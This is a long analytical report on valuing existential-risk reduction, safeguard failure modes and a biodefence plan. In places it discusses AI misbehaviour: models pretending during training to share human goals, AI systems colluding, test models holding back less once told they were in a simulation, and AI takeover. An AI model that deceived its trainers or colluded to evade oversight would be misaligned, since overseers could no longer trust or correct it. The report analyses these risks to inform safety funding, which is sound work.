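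So far, this report has given survival a single, unspecified value. Many people think the value is enormous, because humanity might last for millions of years, and conclude that even a tiny increase in the chance of survival justifies almost any expense. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high estimates of risk often weaken this case. People who make the case tend to assume that high estimates strengthen it, as Vanderbilt University's article about him, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), observes.

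His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives each century that humanity survives the same value v. In every century there is the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

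Suppose a funder cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk has cancelled out. When r is high, there is more danger to remove, but the future that a funder saves is proportionally shorter because something else will probably end it. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If the funder instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, the benefit is smaller when r is higher. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when r is 0.2% and only 0.005v when r is 20%.

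Thorstad tests whether more favorable assumptions would make reducing the risk enormously valuable. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If the centuries are equally valuable but today's funder could cut the risk by 10% in all of them, the gain would still be only five-ninths of a century.

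His argument is about astronomical value, but a grant can be excellent without it. If 10 billion people live through each century, v is a trillion years of life. A $10 million grant that reduced this century's total risk by a millionth of its size would save a million years of life, at $10 each. That is ten times as cost-effective as the global health benchmark. It is hard to know, though, whether the grant would reduce the risk by that much.

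In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to biological defence. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its size. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. In their most favourable case, where that risk is 2% per century, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents.

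That price is calculated without the other risks that might kill the people the programme saves. If extinction risks total 20% a century, Thorstad puts the price at $50. The price also depends on the programme lowering biological risk in every century, which is a lot to expect from money spent now. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the price is $250, or 2,000 times the original figure. If the biological risk is smaller, the price can be thousands or even millions of dollars.

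This is the same effect as the factor (1 − b) in the survival formula, repeated for every later century. Thorstad is right that a funder shouldn't ignore it. But his prices count only the benefit of preventing extinction, and a programme of that size would presumably also prevent smaller pandemics.

### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If people get through it, the risk might fall much lower and stay there.

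Thorstad works out what this would do to his result. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and a lower figure s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. The second is the gain from reaching safety, which can be very large if the dangerous period is short and the later period is very safe. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only about a tenth of a century at either level of later risk, because humanity would almost certainly not survive the dangerous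 period.

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, the person should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If it lasts for a year, survival is practically impossible, and the person would do better to enjoy whatever days are left.

He doubts that the danger will be brief. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds few details about how that would happen or why it would lower the risk so much. Greater unity between countries would help, because each would then protect everybody instead of only its own citizens. He calculates that this would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's people, which is still far too little.

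Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk can eventually fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model's risk comes from consumption, whereas most of the danger that worries pessimists comes from technology. Safety research produces new technology too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The result also depends on societies spending the best possible amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

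These are good objections to the two arguments, but Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here. A superintelligence that shared human goals, or that people could control, might manage all the other risks. The dangerous period would then end when it arrived, perhaps within decades, and b would be the last large risk humanity faced. Most people who put the danger from superintelligence far above every other danger seem to think roughly this. Whether they are right is a question about AI, and Thorstad says only that it would take more than a paper to answer.

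The value of a safeguard depends heavily on how much risk remains after superintelligence. Suppose b is 99% and halving a adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of long-run survival. If the later risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries, or 4 trillion years of life, and 0.02% of that is 800 million years, which equals the benefit to people alive in the meantime. If the later risk is 0.1% a century, the long-run benefit is about 250 times as large. So an adviser who counts all future lives, and thinks superintelligence would either kill everyone or make the world safe, has reason to value even a very small increase in the chance of long-run survival.

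A funder who does not want to rely on such numbers can check whether the grant is worth making just for its benefits to people alive before superintelligence. If it is, the funder does not need to settle the dispute about the distant future. If the grant looks worthwhile only because of the distant future, the funder should say that it is a bet on the danger being temporary.

### When the funder does not know b

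Few people can confidently give b a single value. Suppose a funder thinks that 6%, 60% and 99% are equally likely. Halving a would then add 1.88, 0.8 or 0.02 points, for an average of 0.9. About 70% of that average comes from the case where b is 6%, so most of the safeguard's long-run value comes from cases where the later threat turns out to be survivable.

Common advice is to plan for the worlds where action can make a difference. *Different senses of alignment by default*, a forum post, calls them "affectable worlds". Extra effort on alignment is wasted if AI companies would make their systems safe anyway, and it probably fails if the problem is almost impossible. The post therefore recommends concentrating on the worlds between these extremes, although it gives them a probability of slightly less than 50%. It multiplies the probability of each kind of world by the value and tractability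 of an intervention there.

This is sound as long as the calculation includes the probability of each case. If a funder is 90% sure that b is 99% and sees a 10% chance that it is 6%, halving a is worth 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.88, or about 0.21 points. Nine tenths of that comes from the less likely case. A funder who assumed that b was 6% would enter 1.88 points, about nine times too much.

The assumption could also lead the funder to choose the wrong grant. If b is 6%, a safeguard that halves a is worth 1.88 points, while a campaign that takes one point off b is worth 0.96. Once the funder includes the bleak world, the campaign is still worth 0.96 points, but the safeguard is worth only 0.21. If the campaign could succeed only in the hopeful world, though, it would be worth 0.096 points, and the safeguard would again be better. The funder therefore needs to estimate what each grant would do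 in each world before averaging.

It also matters to calculate the benefit separately for each scenario, because both risks depend on the speed of AI progress. In the earlier illustration, fast progress brought a 2% risk of biological catastrophe and a 30% risk of takeover, while slow progress brought 20% and 5%. If either catastrophe would be existential, halving the biological risk raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points if progress is fast and 9.5 if it is slow. With even odds on the speed, the average is 5.1 points. A funder who first averaged each risk across the two scenarios would get only 4.5, because that method ignores that the biological risk is higher in the scenario where people are more likely to survive AI.

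Survival may also be worth more in some worlds than in others. Forethought estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is 30–50% more valuable when AI fully automates AI research around 2035 than when it does so by the end of 2027. This is mainly because very fast progress makes it more likely that a few people seize power. On this view, removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the slower world is worth as much as removing 1.3 to 1.5 points in the faster one. The percentages rest on Forethought's own judgements about politics, including a controversial one about Chinese influence. A funder might reasonably ignore them, but it is harder to dispute multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of survival.

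### Yudkowsky's warning about convenient worlds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 argued that humanity was very unlikely to survive AI, and that people should work to raise the log odds of survival anyway. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts equally, even when they are tiny. A safeguard therefore keeps some of its value on this scale even when survival is very unlikely. Halving a from 4% to 2% multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.02, whether b is 60% or 99%.

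People who have already decided to work on survival can use log odds to choose between projects, which would all look worthless if they rounded each project's effect to zero. Log odds are less suitable for deciding whether to fund such work at all, because raising the chance of survival from 0.96% to 0.98% is still a gain of 0.02 percentage points, and the funder could have spent the money on something else.

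Yudkowsky warned that when the odds are poor, people tend to assume they live in a world where their favourite plan can work, on the grounds that nothing matters otherwise. One commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to his post, recalled him saying that a person can do this about once. People who do it repeatedly end up planning for a fantasy. A plan for screening might assume that superintelligence is decades away, that every country will join and that attackers will not find another supplier. If each assumption has an independent 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 3%. A funder who calculates the benefit as if they were all true overstates it by a factor of about 37, unless the plan still does some good when one of them fails.

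The reply, by a user called landfish, agrees with the warning but rejects the gloomy slogan. Card players who are losing look for their "outs", the few draws that could still win the game, and play to benefit if one comes up. Landfish distinguishes an unlikely assumption that people make because it is comforting from something that has to go right for people to survive at all. It is reasonable to work on the second even if the rest of the plan will probably fail. Getting through the years before superintelligence is an example. People have to survive the earlier threat to reach the later one, so a funder can work on *a* without pretending that *b* is low.

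Other commenters objected that card players know what is in the deck, while people facing AI do not know all their outs and may be wrong about the ones they think they see. One commenter gave the example of buying time. A drastic plan to buy time can look rational, despite terrible side effects, to someone who assumes there is no other way to survive, and people often make that assumption without noticing. A safeguard such as screening is easier to defend because it also protects people from existing dangers. If a safeguard would do serious harm and its only benefit is a slightly better chance against superintelligence, the funder should want much stronger evidence of that benefit.

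## Recognising safeguards that are useless or harmful

The calculations so far hold only if a safeguard lowers the risk it targets, and some safeguards don't. A measure that appears to halve the chance of an attack may only send the attackers elsewhere, or it may reassure people so much that they drop a better precaution. Many of these faults can be fixed, so a funder who finds one still has to decide whether to refuse the grant or ask for a different design.

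### Attackers who change their methods

In January 1973, after a wave of hijackings, US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell steeply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of each type of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988 to look for changes after each new policy. The detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, sieges and assassinations increased. Fortifying American embassies led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run.

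Metal detectors may not have reduced the total number of terrorist incidents. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, add that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so the switch may have made things worse. The detectors also became less effective against hijackings around 1980, when hijackers got past them with plastic guns or bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable.

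According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security from this period found about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, with no significant change in the total. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because four of the five studies used data from the same two decades. The review also counted incidents rather than the harm they did, so on these figures the detectors were still worth having if the average extra attack did less than 92% as much harm as a hijacking.

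Hijackers also had different motives. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, found fewer new hijacking attempts after metal detectors and police appeared at checkpoints, and fewer attempts to divert aircraft to Cuba once Cuba made hijacking a crime. A group that wants a ransom, publicity or the release of prisoners can get them by hijacking or kidnapping, but kidnapping is no use to someone who only wants to get to Cuba.

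A safeguard loses some of its benefit when the attackers it blocks switch to another method. Let s be the share of blocked attackers who switch, and m the ratio of the expected harm from the new attack to that from the blocked one. The safeguard keeps a fraction 1 − sm of the benefit it would have if nobody switched. If half the attackers switch to a method that does half the expected harm, it keeps 75%. If all of them switch to a method that does 20% more, the safeguard increases expected harm.

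Ordinary criminals switch to other places or targets less than many people assume. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the evaluations' 572 checks for side effects, and the benefit spread to unprotected places or targets in 27%, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to nearby areas, on average, than the measure had prevented.

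A later review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, is less reassuring. *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures* reports that crime moved in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for this, and that benefits spread in 30 of the 33 that looked for that. CREST concludes that benefits are more likely to spread than crime is to move, but researchers may have looked for spreading benefits where they expected to find them. Most of the evidence is about crime moving to nearby places. CREST says much less is known about changes of target or tactics, which matter more for terrorism. At the port of Rotterdam, for example, tighter security led cocaine traffickers to rely on port employees, who could get round the checks.

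Blocked attackers are most likely to switch to another method or target if they are strongly motivated, already know another method and can find a suitable target nearby. A student who orders a dangerous sequence out of curiosity will probably stop when a company refuses the order. A determined group may try another supplier, and a superintelligence would presumably find a completely different route.

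The remedy is to cover the closest alternative routes at the same time, or to choose a defence, such as air filters, that works no matter where the attacker got the pathogen. Evaluators should also measure harm across all the likely routes, because a count of blocked orders would look excellent even if every refused customer got what they wanted elsewhere.

### Barriers with one gap left

Suppose ten companies sell synthetic DNA and nine of them screen every order perfectly. If all attackers know which company doesn't screen, the screening stops none of them. If they choose a company at random and give up when it refuses, the screening stops 90% of them.

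Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. If half of them know which companies don't screen, each of the first nine companies to start screening stops another 5% of attackers, and the tenth stops the remaining 55%. The last company to start screening therefore achieves the most, whereas each extra unit of effort usually achieves less than the one before.

This can mislead a funder in either direction. A funder who judges the ninth company's screening by its immediate effect will see a gain of 5% and may withdraw just before the project becomes valuable. If there is a 20% chance that signing up the ninth company leads to a law that binds the tenth, the expected gain is 16% (5% + 0.2 × 55%). But a funder who credits each company with a tenth of the finished barrier will overpay if the barrier is never finished. The US screening policy for federally funded science could lead to a finished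 barrier or remain a partial one.

Supporters of an unfinished measure may also come to treat it as finished. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early on AI, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

To recognise a threshold, the funder can ask what the world would have gained if the work stopped halfway. Half-finished air cleaning and testing would still slow a measles outbreak, but half a fence may be worth nothing. If most of the benefit comes at the end, the funder should look for a credible plan to close the last gap and some idea of who would pay for it. Where nobody can close the gap, watching it may help, because when nine companies out of ten screen, the police know to look at the tenth.

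### Safeguards that fail together

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If whatever defeats one also defeats the others, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third add no protection.

Even a rare common cause can greatly increase the chance that all the safeguards fail together. Suppose each of the three safeguards fails 10% of the time overall, including a 1% chance of an event that defeats them all, such as a thief stealing the one password that controls them. If their other failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is about 1.07%, more than ten times what it would be if all their failures were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower it only to 1.01%. Halving the chance of the common cause instead would lower it to 0.59%.

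Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied this idea to seven techniques for making AI systems safe. From the research literature they drew up seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost, including any loss of performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
- AI systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
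- Several AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

They then decided, technique by technique, which conditions would be a problem. The counts below come from their table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
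|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the highly rated ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
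| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are the cheapest and easiest to add to present systems, and they share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the techniques' reliance on today's standard training process. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate might expose a pretending AI that representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's other problems. Neither protects against a model that learns the wrong lesson, a condition that threatens every technique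 except Scientist AI.

These are two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and they ran no experiments. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification as free of problems with pretence and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting shared conditions also doesn't show how correlated the failures are, because it leaves out how likely each condition is and how often a technique fails when it occurs. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Still, it is hard to dispute their advice that a somewhat less reliable technique can be the better one to fund if it fails for different reasons.

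Anthropic's test incidents in 2026 show how a single mistake can weaken two safeguards. A misunderstanding left the test machines online, which removed their isolation. It also meant that Anthropic was wrong when it told the models they were in a simulation, and being told this gave them less reason to hold back.

Extra safeguards can add new causes of failure. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that this could increase the danger. Any new guard might steal from the site or help others attack it. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help an attacker, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one who would, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance. Guards may also pay less attention when they expect colleagues to be watching, and managers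 who feel well protected may take more risks.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system on a computer and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds that a larger force may weaken guards' sense of belonging to a valued team, and cites interviews suggesting that such effects had appeared at some American plants. But he points out, as Sagan acknowledged, that these arguments call for careful thought about the number of guards and don't show that more guards would bring no benefit.

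Before paying for another safeguard, the funder can list what each existing one depends on, such as a supplier, a piece of software, a group of staff or an assumption about the attacker. If several safeguards depend on the same thing, the money may do more good if it is spent on that shared dependency than on a new safeguard.

### People who feel safer than they are

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that America's first car safety rules, which made manufacturers fit seat belts, had not reduced the number of drivers killed. He argued that crashes had become less deadly, but that drivers who felt protected drove more recklessly and crashed more often. Economists call this risk compensation.

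Later evidence supports only a weak version of the claim. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other research in which belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced deaths. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every US jurisdiction and also found that belts save lives, though fewer than the government had estimated. They calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, and found no significant support for risk compensation. After Newfoundland made belts compulsory, its drivers did not drive faster or follow other cars more closely. Weak evidence from elsewhere suggests that belt laws led to more deaths among people outside the cars.

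Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work". In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says he was never against seat belts and that critics dispute the size of the effect, not the basic theory. His theory is that a rule changes what people can do but not their reasons for wanting to do it. This helps predict where compensation will be large. Drivers who speed gain a few minutes and risk their own lives. AI companies can gain a great deal by releasing a more powerful system, and strangers would bear most of the risk, so the reassuring results about drivers may not apply to them.

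A safeguard could also make people less willing to deal with the cause of a danger. The closest experiments are about climate change, and their results differ. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments in which people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure, enrolling households in green electricity by default. They suggested that the mild measure gave people false hope of an easy solution. Christine Merk and colleagues found in 2016 that Germans who had learned about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere bought more carbon offsets than those who hadn't, perhaps because the idea alarmed them.

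Neither experiment involved AI, and both measured the choices of individuals rather than governments. But their results make it hard to assume that a fallback always weakens prevention, or that it never does. When the researchers in the carbon tax experiments told people how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect disappeared, and people still supported the mild measure.

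Something similar should work for screening, whose supporters can say how many dangerous orders they expect it to miss and that it would not stop a superintelligence. The funder should worry if officials start citing screening as a reason to relax other precautions, particularly more effective ones. One official who has cancelled a programme because of screening is much stronger evidence of this than general talk of complacency.

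### Safety that lets AI grow more powerful before it fails

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures may increase the danger from AI. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so a friend who knows this should refuse to give it to her.

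Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI system will at some point suffer a serious safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

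If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which one to give up. They exempt most ordinary precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't produce more powerful burglars.

Some evidence supports the third premise. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them in 2025 with additional safeguards. Without those safeguards, the companies might have held some of the models back. Dung and Mai note that training on human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer.

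Optimists reject the first premise because they hope safety will improve faster than the danger grows, so that a serious failure may never happen. If the chance of failure is 1% this year and halves every year, the total chance over all future years is only about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep halving the risk. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and machines, so its reliability is limited. Safety also requires precision, while a powerful system can do damage at random. And if safety and danger stay roughly in balance, chance will sometimes give danger the advantage, and the results will be worse the later this happens.

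The argument holds even if failure isn't certain. Suppose an early failure is sure to happen without a safeguard, and a later one would be ten times as bad. The safeguard then reduces expected harm only if it has a better than 90% chance of preventing failure for good. This demanding standard matters much less if an early failure would already kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if the damage has a limit, their argument applies only up to the point at which a failure might be fatal, though they suggest that AI could do things worse than killing everyone.

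Other people accept that AI will fail but hope to reduce the harm, as a net would by catching the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures have limits too, because nobody can bring back the dead, and that they can change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. Equal chances of a failure in year 5 or year 15 give an average of 125, even though the average date is the same. But Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures such as antivirals, as long as these don't encourage faster AI development. They also accept that fixed handles on the cliff, which make a fall both less likely and less severe, could be a great idea.

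Other replies concern more than the first failure. One is that AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble. Another is that a more serious first failure might teach people more and so help them avoid the next one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning would apply again to the next climb.

I find that answer unconvincing because AI developers can restart from where they were, whereas a climber who falls has to start again from the ground. If developers do restart, people suffer the small failure and then the large one, and withholding safety has gained them nothing. The argument therefore depends on the early failure stopping or redirecting AI development, and the four premises don't establish that it would.

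The argument applies best to a safeguard that makes AI systems more useful or is a condition for releasing them. DNA screening does neither, unless AI companies start to cite it as a reason to release models with more biological knowledge. If they do, the funder could press for release limits that do not loosen because of screening. The funder could also favour measures that reduce harm without making AI more attractive to use.

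### Whether to allow small disasters as warnings

Small disasters sometimes lead people to prevent larger ones. American airports installed metal detectors because of hijackings, and a safeguard that had prevented those hijackings might have left the airports unprepared for worse ones. Partial safeguards in AI or biology might likewise prevent the minor disasters that would have frightened governments into action.

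Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, it is plainly right to save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be a larger one. But losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences. Letting the village be destroyed would then mean fewer deaths on average if it lowered the chance of losing the town by more than 6.7 percentage points (2,000 ÷ 30,000).

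With extinction at stake, the figure is far smaller. A pandemic that killed a million people would save as many lives in expectation as it took if it lowered the later chance of losing all 8 billion by an eightieth of a percentage point. If it instead raised that chance by the same amount, perhaps by weakening governments and making countries distrust each other, its expected death toll would double. Nobody can predict how a disaster's political effects would change the risk of extinction to within an eightieth of a point, or even be sure whether they would raise or lower it.

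Warnings have a mixed record at best. Covid did not persuade governments to stop research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alarm weeks before the Hugging Face attack. People can also learn the wrong lesson, or a disaster they expected to stay small can get out of control.

Leaving people unprotected so that their deaths will alarm others also raises a moral objection, because it uses them as a means of persuasion without their consent. Many people would reject this even if it saved more lives overall. A funder who declines a grant because the money would save more lives elsewhere is in a different position, since their plan doesn't depend on anyone dying.

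Warnings can also come without victims. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, but it prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Screening companies that keep records could report how many dangerous orders they refuse and how close each customer came to succeeding. Without screening, nobody would know about those attempts until one worked. The loss of warnings is therefore a reason to add reporting to a safeguard rather than to go without one.

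### When to redesign a safeguard and when to drop it

A fault justifies dropping a safeguard only if, after any repair the funder could afford, the remaining benefit is no longer worth the cost. Suspecting a fault is not enough, because almost any measure might in theory shift attacks elsewhere, make people complacent or, as with missile defence, alarm a rival. The funder needs some evidence of the sign in the first column below before acting on either of the other two columns.

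| Sign of trouble | Redesign the safeguard if | Drop it if |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attackers succeed by another method | The funder can cover the likeliest substitutes or use a defence that works against all of them | The switched attacks do as much harm as the blocked ones, and nobody can cover the substitutes |
| One route stays open | Someone has a credible plan to close it or watch it | Most attackers know about it, and nobody is likely to close or watch it |
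| Several safeguards depend on the same thing | A different supplier, method or team would make their failures more independent | Anything that defeats the existing safeguards would defeat this one too |
| People relax other precautions | Honest figures about what the safeguard misses would correct them | They abandon something more effective and would not reverse the decision |
| Developers use it to justify more powerful AI | They accept limits that the safeguard does not loosen | Its main effect is to speed up or enable the release of systems that could do far more harm |
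| Fewer small disasters alert the public | Reports of blocked attacks and near misses can take their place | Never for this reason alone |

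## A worked case in biological defence

Biology is a good field for trying out these steps, because the same safeguard can be used against threats of almost every level. A mask that filters out a natural influenza virus will also filter out a virus released by a terrorist or an AI. It is also a field where many people think the attacker's advantage is so large that defence is hopeless.

### Whether biology favours the attacker

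Andrew Snyder-Beattie ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, and had spent many years working on the worst biological threats. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimated a 1–3% chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival within the lifetime of people now alive. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said the team believed its plan for defence could at least halve this risk. Snyder-Beattie himself said it could "cut the risk substantially".

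These are one team's judgements. He gave no calculation for either and was recruiting people to carry out the plan at the time. Ajeya gives the same range for biology, but she took it largely from a colleague, so it may not be an independent estimate.

Snyder-Beattie agrees that attacking is cheap. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine, and he thinks an attacker might need only a thousandth or a ten-thousandth as much. The claim that "no defence would work" is roughly true of biology if it means that defence costs far more than attack. But a rich country can afford to outspend a terrorist a thousand to one. He argues that a defender who is willing to pay can protect most people, because a pathogen has to get inside a body to do harm and can't pass through a wall or a good filter. An attacker may well kill the first people exposed,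 but killing everyone depends on the disease spreading, and barriers can stop that.

The plan is a fallback. In 2025 his programme still spent most of its money on prevention, including DNA screening and limits on the weapons information AI models provide.

### The four pillars

The plan's four pillars are protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. The team did not want to rely on a list of likely pathogens, because an attacker could choose one that wasn't on it. The first three pillars are therefore meant to work against an unidentified disease and keep people alive while researchers develop medical countermeasures. The team thought those three could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

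The protective equipment is mainly the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. It lets through about one particle in 100, its filters last about six months, and it can be stored for about 20 years. If a sick person and a healthy person both wear one without an exhalation valve, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them. Snyder-Beattie thinks that would stop even measles. The masks cost around $50 each in 2025, and he was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10. The team estimated that 30 million masks, for Americans who would have to leave home to run power plants, waterworks and hospitals, would cost less than $500 million.

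How consistently people wear the masks matters more than how well the filters work. Suppose each case of a disease would normally infect 15 people, about as many as measles, and people wear masks in 90% of the encounters that could spread it. Nearly all the spread then happens in the other 10%, and each case still infects about 1.5 people. The outbreak shrinks only if people wear masks in more than 93% of those encounters, and better filters barely change that figure. Snyder-Beattie, who had not yet worn one of the masks for a full working week, expects people to be careful when infection means death. But beards break the seal, moisture collects inside, and health workers dislike the masks because they make it hard to talk.

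People must take their masks off to eat and sleep, so the plan also covers buildings. Staying at home is usually enough if a disease passes only from person to person, but if the pathogen survives outdoors, the air inside has to be clean. A fan can push air in through a fine filter, and the slight extra pressure makes air leak outwards through cracks. People could also use glycol vapour, the substance in theatrical fog machines, to dry out microbes and damage their membranes. In still air it can cut airborne pathogens by a factor of up to 10,000, but Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of about 30 in a real building, where the air keeps changing.

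He says the United States already makes enough glycol for its industrial buildings and many homes, and that about 60% of its houses have heating fans strong enough to push air through a hospital-grade filter. These are calculations on paper, and in 2025 nobody was working on the improvised filters full time. The team wanted about $5–10 million a year to test these methods and write instructions for emergencies. That seems a reasonable price even if the tests show that some methods don't work.

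Detection matters most for a disease that spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill, as HIV did. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for sequences that shouldn't be there. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US project that Open Philanthropy funds, was doing this in more than 20 sewage systems. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 it would be able to detect a new pathogen before 1% of people had caught it, a threshold he called "quite late". Detecting it at 0.1% takes about ten times as much sampling, and the team estimated that a good system would cost under $100 million a year.

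How much warning early detection gives depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every three days, they take about 17 days to grow from 1% of the population to half, and 27 days from 0.1%. The extra sampling needed to detect the disease at 0.1% instead of 1% therefore adds only ten days of warning. If infections double once a month, it adds more than three months.

Medical countermeasures would end the emergency. Covid vaccines took almost a year, and developers now aim for 100 days. Snyder-Beattie notes that the Omicron variant infected about 80% of people in China within six weeks, so even a 100-day vaccine could arrive too late without masks to slow the spread. He hopes that medicine will favour defenders in the long run. Anything that copies itself has to take in nutrients and use delicate moving parts, so some molecule should be able to jam it, and the defender can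 choose that molecule after seeing the pathogen. He calls this speculative and doesn't expect it to be ready within a few years.

The pillars also share some weaknesses. A power cut would stop both the fans and the vaccine factories, and a nuclear war could cause a power cut just before a biological attack. The Soviet Union planned to use nuclear and biological weapons in that order. Some Covid vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, so a country that protected only its own workers might still be unable to make a vaccine. The plan also assumes that somebody stops the attacker from releasing one new disease after another. Masks are the least exposed to these weaknesses, since a mask already in someone's cupboard needs neither electricity nor imports.

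### DNA-synthesis screening in 2026

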